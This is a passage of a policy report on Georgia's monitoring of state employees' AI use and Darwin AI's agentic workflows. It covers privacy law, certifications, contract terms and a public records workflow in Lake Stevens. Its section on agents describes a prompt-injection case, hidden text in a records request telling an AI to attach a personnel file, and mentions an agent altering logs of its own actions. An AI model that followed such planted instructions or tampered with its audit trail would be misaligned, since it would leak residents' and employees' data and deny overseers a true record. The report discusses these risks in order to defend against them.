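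Sanford and his editors chose not to name individual employees, but another requester might name them. Georgia's act protects some personal details of public employees, such as their home addresses, but generally not their names. It is less clear whether a purely personal question typed on a state laptop is a public record. An agency could argue that the question has nothing to do with government business, but someone at the agency would have to read it first.

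The Fourth Amendment gives public employees limited protection from searches by their employers. In *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), the US Supreme Court accepted that public employees can have a reasonable expectation of privacy at work, but allowed work-related searches without a warrant if their purpose and scope are reasonable.

The court applied that approach to electronic messages in *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010). A California police sergeant had repeatedly exceeded the message limit on his city pager. Officials read two months of transcripts to check whether the limit was too low for police work, and found that many messages were personal. The justices assumed he had some expectation of privacy, but unanimously upheld the search because it had a legitimate work purpose and was not excessively intrusive.

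Georgia would have a strong case for logging prompts in a state ChatGPT workspace, especially if it told employees in writing what it records. Notice also helps with federal wiretap law, which generally allows interception of a message if one party consents. But Govern would log activity continuously, while the officials in *Quon* read two months of one type of message for a specific reason. A manager who browsed an employee's prompts out of curiosity would have a much weaker defence than an investigator who opened them after an alert.

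Supporters of logging can reply that a work account is for work, and that the public has a right to know how officials use AI. The Bellingham contract case supports them, because the city might never have investigated without the chat. These arguments are much weaker when an employee uses her personal ChatGPT account on a state laptop during lunch. To enforce its rule on accounts, the agency needs to know only that the account was personal. If Govern blocks the session before she types anything, the agency will not store private prompts she might have entered, such as a question about her health.

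Monitoring could also change what employees ask. They might stop using AI for personal matters, which an agency would probably welcome. They might also stop asking basic questions that make them look incompetent, or ask them on their phones instead. The Washington logs can't show how large these effects would be, because employees apparently wrote most of the prompts without expecting a reporter to read them. Lund became more careful about keeping her chats after the request, but she is only one elected official, and she had been questioned in public.

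GTA could measure the effect in Georgia using OpenAI's count of messages in the state's workspace. Govern would be a poor source for the starting figures because GTA would have to monitor staff before telling them about it. If OpenAI's count fell sharply in the month after GTA explained the logging, and returned to normal in agencies where only investigators could read prompts, access rules would be the likely reason.

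### A central store as a target

If hackers broke into a log of prompts, they could steal in one place what employees had typed into many tools. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 state employees each write ten prompts a day for 250 working days a year, and 1% of the prompts contain PII. The damage from a breach would depend heavily on how long the agency kept the full text:

| Full text kept for | Prompts in the store | Prompts with PII |
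|---|---|---|
| 21 working days, about a month | 2.1 million | 21,000 |
| 1 year | 25 million | 250,000 |
| 5 years | 125 million | 1.25 million |

Govern's redaction would lower these numbers if the log kept only the redacted text. Each extra copy of a conversation would raise the risk, and the state would have three to protect if ChatGPT Enterprise and Govern both stored it and the employee also saved it in a folder, as GTA's guideline recommends. An agency could keep the full text in one system and use Govern only to record the account, time, rule and alert.

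This objection supports limiting and protecting the log, but it is a weak argument against keeping one. Without a log, the prompts would still exist in the AI companies' systems, including in personal accounts that the state cannot secure or search.

### SOC 2, TX-RAMP and GovRAMP

Darwin's product page at Carahsoft describes its technology as "TX-RAMP (Level 2), SOC 2 Type II, and GovRAMP (In Progress) certified". The three programmes assess different things, and the "In Progress" label means Darwin had not yet obtained GovRAMP certification.

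In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls. Every report covers security, and a company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. A Type I report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also tests whether they worked over a period, often several months to a year. The accounting profession keeps no public register of these reports, so GTA would have to ask Darwin for its report. GTA should check the dates, the exceptions the auditors found and whether the report covers confidentiality and privacy, none of which Carahsoft mentions.

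TX-RAMP is the Texas programme for cloud services that process state agencies' data. According to GovRAMP, Level 1 is for public information or low-impact systems, and Level 2 is for confidential or regulated data in more important systems. Darwin AI announced in late 2025 that the Texas Department of Information Resources had awarded it Level 2. The announcement and Carahsoft's page are both sales material, but GTA can check the claim on the official list of certified products, which the Texas Administrative Code requires the department to publish. The list covers products, so GTA should look for the exact service it plans to use. If Georgia ran Govern in its own cloud, the certificate would be little evidence of how well Georgia had secured that cloud.

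GovRAMP matters most to Georgia, which has based its requirements for new cloud contracts on it since October. Products can earn four verified statuses, according to GovRAMP's *Authorized Product List* (2021):

| Status | What the product has shown |
|---|---|
| Core | It has 60 basic security controls |
| Ready | It meets a set of minimum requirements |
| Provisionally Authorized | It meets the full requirements, but relies on another technology that is not yet authorised |
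| Authorized | It complies with every control required for its level of risk |

GovRAMP's own staff check Core products, while outside assessors examine products in the other three groups.

Carahsoft's "In Progress" label is vague and is not one of these statuses. GovRAMP's *Program Participants* uses labels such as "Progressing", "Pending" and "In Process" for unverified products. According to GovRAMP's *Progressing Security Snapshot Program*, a product now needs only a score above zero on a security snapshot to be listed as "Progressing". The scores are confidential, but a government can ask a company for its score during a purchase. The directory's "LaunchPad" entry is a sign-on tool for schools made by ClassLink, a company unrelated to Darwin.

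Darwin's Texas certificate would not automatically fill this gap. Slides from GovRAMP (2026) show how a company can use a GovRAMP status to qualify in Texas, where Core status is enough for Level 2, but they don't describe a way to use a Texas certificate to get a GovRAMP status. GTA should therefore get Darwin's exact GovRAMP status in writing, along with a date for reaching the next status.

### Questions that only the contract can answer

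A fully authorised product can still hold too much data for too long or let too many people read it. Limits on retention and access depend on the agreement between GTA and Darwin, and neither has published the terms.

| Subject | What the contract should settle |
|---|---|
| Retention | How long Darwin keeps full prompts, excerpts and alerts, and whether each agency can set different periods |
| Access | Who at Darwin, GTA and the agency can read a prompt, for what reasons, and whether the system records each viewing |
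| Ownership | Whether the state owns the logs, and whether Darwin may use them to improve its product or calculate its published statistics |
| Records requests | How quickly Darwin must search and export logs, in what format and at whose expense |
| Breaches | How soon Darwin must report one, and who pays to notify residents |
| End of the contract | How the state retrieves its records, and when Darwin deletes its copies and backups |

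Access to recorded prompts needs particular care when GTA and the agencies share oversight, as they could in Darwin AI's Enterprise version. GTA might need to know that a public health department had 40 alerts in a week, but it would rarely need to read the patient details that triggered them. The contract could give GTA only the alert totals and keep the text of the prompts with the department.

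If Darwin erased everything on the day the contract ended, it might destroy chats that Georgia must keep for five years or permanently under the retention schedule. The state would need to export those chats first and test that it could open and search them without Darwin's software.

GTA can't assume its existing rules cover these points. SS-25-001 requires contracts for generative AI to address data retention, but Govern, which monitors AI tools, may not count as generative AI.

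## The planned second stage of automated workflows

Govern oversees how employees use AI, while Darwin LaunchPad would let AI carry out parts of their work. In the June announcement, GTA and Darwin AI wrote that agencies would use LaunchPad for "mission-specific agentic workflows", but they gave no examples. Deshpande gave none in his answers to Government Technology, and neither did Darwin AI when it mentioned Georgia in its July release on Darwin Enterprise. There is no public sign that a Georgia agency has started building such a workflow. A GTA employee built the travel-planning agent before the deal, and nobody has linked it to LaunchPad.

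### From chatbots to agents

LaunchPad combines ready-made applications with workflows that Darwin's team designs for a particular agency, according to Darwin AI's *Build the AI Your Agency Actually Needs*. The ready-made applications include RedactIt and BidChecker, which presumably redact documents and check suppliers' bids. Agency staff don't have to write code, and the workflows connect to the agency's existing systems. Darwin lists human approvals, audit trails and policy enforcement as built-in features. In March 2026 Darwin AI was still building several LaunchPad workloads on Amazon's cloud, so parts of the product may be quite new.

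A caseworker who asks ChatGPT to summarise a letter gets text back, and nothing else happens until she acts on it. An agentic workflow could open the letter when it arrives, look up the resident's case, email her to ask for a missing payslip and set a deadline for her reply. NASCIO's *Beyond Generation* (2026) divides the change into five phases:

| Phase | What the AI does | Example | Role of people |
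|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with single tasks | Drafting a letter | Do the work and make the decisions |
| 2 | Keeps track of context | A chatbot that draws on agency policy | Remain the main operators |
| 3 | Takes limited actions | Filing a help ticket after a conversation | Review or approve |
| 4 | Manages many steps across several systems | Guiding an application from intake to decision | Oversee, handle exceptions and keep final authority |
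| 5 | Starts work unprompted | Contacting residents who need to act | Not specified |

NASCIO places the "tipping point" at phase 3. An agency can reach that phase without buying anything if a supplier adds abilities to an existing tool or staff give the tool more responsibility. GTA reviews tools before purchase, so it could miss this change, just as it could miss a new summary button. Eight states told NASCIO they already had some agentic tools in production.

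Longer workflows are also more likely to contain an error. A five-step workflow that gets each step right 95% of the time gets all five right only about 77% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. To get all five right 95% of the time, it would need about 99% accuracy at every step.

### Public records requests in Lake Stevens

Darwin AI's most detailed public example of a LaunchPad workflow comes from Lake Stevens, Washington. In a case study, Darwin AI describes a workflow that would read each public disclosure request, retrieve records from the city's systems, redact them and draft a response. According to the case study, the city "is building" the workflow, so the example is not yet evidence of how a finished one performs.

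The City of Lake Stevens' *Public Records Act Policy* (2023) sets out the existing process. The table compares it with Darwin's description of the planned workflow:

| Step | What people do under the city's policy | What the workflow would do |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the request | The records officer responds within five business days and asks for clarification if necessary | Read the request |
| Search | The officer works out where records might be, and departments search for them | Retrieve records from city systems |
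| Review | The officer identifies exempt material, with a legal adviser if necessary | Redact the records |
| Explain | The city gives the legal basis for each redaction or withheld record | Draft a response |
| Decide | The officer makes the final decision on disclosure with a legal adviser | Nothing described |
| Appeal | The city's public records attorney reconsiders a refusal, normally within two days | Nothing described |

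In Darwin's version, staff begin their review after the workflow has interpreted the request, chosen where to search, and produced a draft. If the workflow misses a folder, the draft gives the clerk no sign that anything is missing. The city could reduce this risk by having the clerk approve the search plan before the workflow runs.

A workflow connected to city databases also can't search employees' personal devices or accounts. The city's policy requires employees who use these for city business to search them if they are likely to contain relevant records. Darwin also doesn't explain how it would handle a request for information held only in an employee's personnel file, which requires the city to notify the employee and any union first.

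Brett Gailey, the mayor at the time, said his ideal system would work overnight so that "my clerk wakes up in the morning with an 80% solution". Darwin calls the 80% a projected result. It could mean 80% of the records, the redactions or the working time. If a set of documents contains 100 details that the city must redact and the workflow finds 80, the clerk still has to read every page to find the other 20. She may therefore save much less than 80% of her time.

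The city's starting workload is also unclear. Gailey said that six of his 140 employees worked entirely on disclosure requests, which would be roughly 12,000 hours a year. But staff spent only 1,382 hours, less than one full-time job, on all public records requests in 2022, according to city documents cited in The Herald's *Lake Stevens starts charging for police body camera footage* (2023). The workload may have grown enormously since then, or the two figures may count different work.

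The 2022 staff time cost $93,000, or about $67 an hour. Darwin advertises savings of more than 20 hours a month per LaunchPad workflow and a typical payback period of 90 days, but gives no source for either figure. At $67 an hour, saving 20 hours a month for three months would be worth about $4,000, so a workflow that saved only that much time could cost no more than that if it were to pay for itself in 90 days.

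Video could limit the savings further. The Herald reported that Lake Stevens staff timed their work for eight months and estimated that each minute of body camera footage took two to four minutes to redact. Darwin's case study doesn't mention video, so an hour of footage might still take a person up to four hours.

Better evidence may come from the city's reports to the state. Washington agencies that spend at least $100,000 a year on records requests must report 15 measures to JLARC, the state legislature's audit committee. Lake Stevens spent $124,000 in 2022, including legal advice and its request system. If it still spends at least $100,000, its reports from before and after the launch could show whether response times and costs changed. The reports wouldn't show how many private details the workflow missed, so the city would also need to check a sample of redacted records.

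Gailey, the only city official quoted in the case study, resigned effective 13 April 2026 to move to Idaho, according to The Herald's *Lake Stevens Mayor Brett Gailey announces resignation* (2026). GTA would learn more from the clerks who handle the requests. A Georgia agency would have an initial deadline of three business days under the state's Open Records Act, compared with five in Lake Stevens.

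### Why rules about prompts are not enough

GTA wrote SS-25-001 mainly for an employee who types a prompt, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. The standard would still apply to agents built on generative AI, but several of its rules would be hard to use as written.

The rule against entering PII without approval depends on a person entering it, but a records workflow would fetch residents' details from a database by itself. The agency would therefore have to decide in advance which databases the workflow may open. State credentials identify the employee who signs in to ChatGPT, but an overnight workflow may run under its own account, so the agency would also have to name someone responsible for what that account does.

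Staff must also review AI output before anyone uses it officially. With a chatbot, they can do this before acting on the response. An agent that emails a resident or closes an application has already used its output, so a review afterwards comes too late. The standard also requires saving the prompt and response, but these would not be enough to investigate an agent's mistake. An investigator would also need to know which files the agent opened, what it changed and who approved the change.

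Agents can also receive instructions from outsiders. For example, someone could submit a records request with a line in tiny white text telling the AI to attach the police chief's personnel file. A clerk who noticed the line would ignore it, but a badly protected agent might follow it. NASCIO warns that attackers can manipulate agents into opening sensitive data or misusing trusted systems, and that one bad instruction can spread quickly across several systems. A records workflow is particularly exposed because it processes text from strangers.

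Georgia may also need to revise how it describes AI. Under the state's guidance, staff should avoid describing AI as working on its own or as taking over official decisions from people. An agency that accurately described an overnight workflow might seem to break that rule.

### Georgia's advice on agents

Deshpande addressed some of these problems in the Local Government AI Playbook of November 2026. According to Quinlan, the playbook advises governments that adopt agents to limit their permissions at first, require human approval for consequential actions, keep detailed activity logs and have a way to disable the systems quickly. The playbook is for cities and counties, so state agencies don't have to follow it, but it is a good indication of GTA's thinking.

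For a records workflow, limited permissions could mean that the agent can read the permit database but not change it, and cannot open personnel files. NASCIO also suggests giving agents credentials that expire quickly, so that a stolen credential would be useful for only minutes.

Human approval works only if the agency requires it for the right actions. NASCIO's examples are deleting data, transferring money and publishing content. Releasing records to a requester should require approval too, because the city can't take them back. But if a clerk also has to approve 60 routine database searches a day, she may start clicking "approve" without reading, as people do with repeated security warnings.

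NASCIO recommends tamper-proof logs. Without them, an agent with broad access might be able to alter the record of its own actions. Staff also need the log after a shutdown. If a city stops an agent halfway through sending 100 letters, staff need to know which residents have received one and be able to finish the work by hand. GTA's older AI standard already requires agencies to plan for losing a tool, so state agencies could extend those plans to agents.

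Thomas raised some of the same concerns in April, when she told Government Technology, "You can't give these agents access to everything." GTA could turn the playbook's four points into a binding standard for state agencies before the first LaunchPad workflow starts. Otherwise, a small city that follows the playbook could have clearer rules on agents than a state department.

### One supplier for the workflows and their oversight

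If Georgia uses both products, Darwin will supply some of the AI systems that its own software oversees. Darwin argues that building workflows on Govern keeps them, in the words of its reseller, Carahsoft, "compliant, auditable, and policy-aligned from the start". The argument has some merit, since an agency that built ten workflows with ten suppliers might have ten log formats and ten sets of permissions. With a single platform, an investigator could trace a wrongly released document through one system, and GTA could change a rule for all workflows at once.

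Darwin also has a financial interest in agencies moving from oversight to automation. In *AI for Government*, Horing, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) explained why their firm, Insight Partners, led Darwin's Series A round. They wrote that agencies "graduate to LaunchPad" once governance is in place, and that Darwin's work on trust opens a "massive downstream opportunity" to automate administrative work. Darwin would therefore earn more if an agency's governance data suggested that the agency was ready for LaunchPad. However, this is an investor's view of the business and not evidence that Darwin would hide a fault.

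The conflict could affect ordinary product decisions. Govern gives AI tools risk scores, and Darwin would have to decide how to score its own applications. If an agency bought an agent from a competitor, Darwin would also decide how much of that agent's activity Govern could monitor. Even if Darwin acted in good faith, the two products could share a fault. If an error in Darwin's software made a workflow open the wrong file and also kept the event out of the log, the audit trail would not show the mistake.

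Even if a workflow can be audited, someone has to do the auditing. A reviewer independent of Darwin could compare Govern's log with the access records of the agency's database. If the database recorded 300 opened files and Govern recorded 280, 20 would be missing from Govern's log. The reviewer could also submit test requests containing planted private details and check a sample of finished cases against the original documents. To be useful, the reviewer would need the power to suspend a workflow.

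SS-25-001 already requires agencies to audit their generative AI systems every year, so GTA could add a rule barring Darwin and the staff who run a workflow from auditing it. GTA already has the power to do the audits itself, but it chose Darwin and has publicly tied its AI strategy to the partnership, so it has more reason to want good results than the state auditor or another firm would. Outside audits would cost money, and an agency could reasonably spend less on auditing a workflow that sorts invoices than on auditing one that releases residents' records.

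### Deciding whether to use AI

Good oversight can't justify an automated workflow that an agency doesn't need. Six days after the Georgia announcement, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, published *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), a memo by Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch. They argued that too many state leaders accept claims about AI's public benefits at face value and jump to "how" to use AI before deciding whether to use it at all. They were especially concerned about consequential decisions in areas such as healthcare, housing and policing.

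Georgia has some defences against this criticism. The Georgia Technology Authority (GTA) must approve generative AI before agencies buy it, and its traffic-light table rules out some uses, including eligibility decisions. GTA explained in August 2025 that agencies submit a proposal and accept rules on data and reporting to test a high-risk use in the innovation lab's sandbox. The test helps determine whether the use is ready for production. Deshpande's playbook also tells local governments to start with a problem instead of a product.

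A successful test shows that a tool can do a job but doesn't establish that the agency should use it. GTA describes the sandbox as a way to "scale successful pilots statewide" and does not mention comparing the AI with a simpler solution. It has not published how many proposals it has refused or pilots it has stopped. Deshpande told Government Technology that the conversation was moving from how to use AI to how to scale it responsibly, both of which Ozer and Hirsch would probably regard as questions about "how".

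The criticism applies less strongly to a workflow that checks invoices than to one that affects residents' rights, but asking whether to automate could save money even on routine work. Suppose a city receives 1,000 records requests a year and 400 are for the same inspection reports. It could publish those reports online and answer future requests with a link, which the Lake Stevens policy already allows. That might remove much of the work without using an agent or giving an AI system access to every city database.

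GTA could build this comparison into its approval process. An agency that proposed a LaunchPad workflow would have to describe the problem, the cheapest solution without AI, the people a mistake would harm, and the results that would lead the agency to end the workflow. GTA could then publish its decisions, including refusals. If GTA approved all of the first 50 proposals without changes, outsiders would have good reason to doubt that it was seriously considering whether to use AI.
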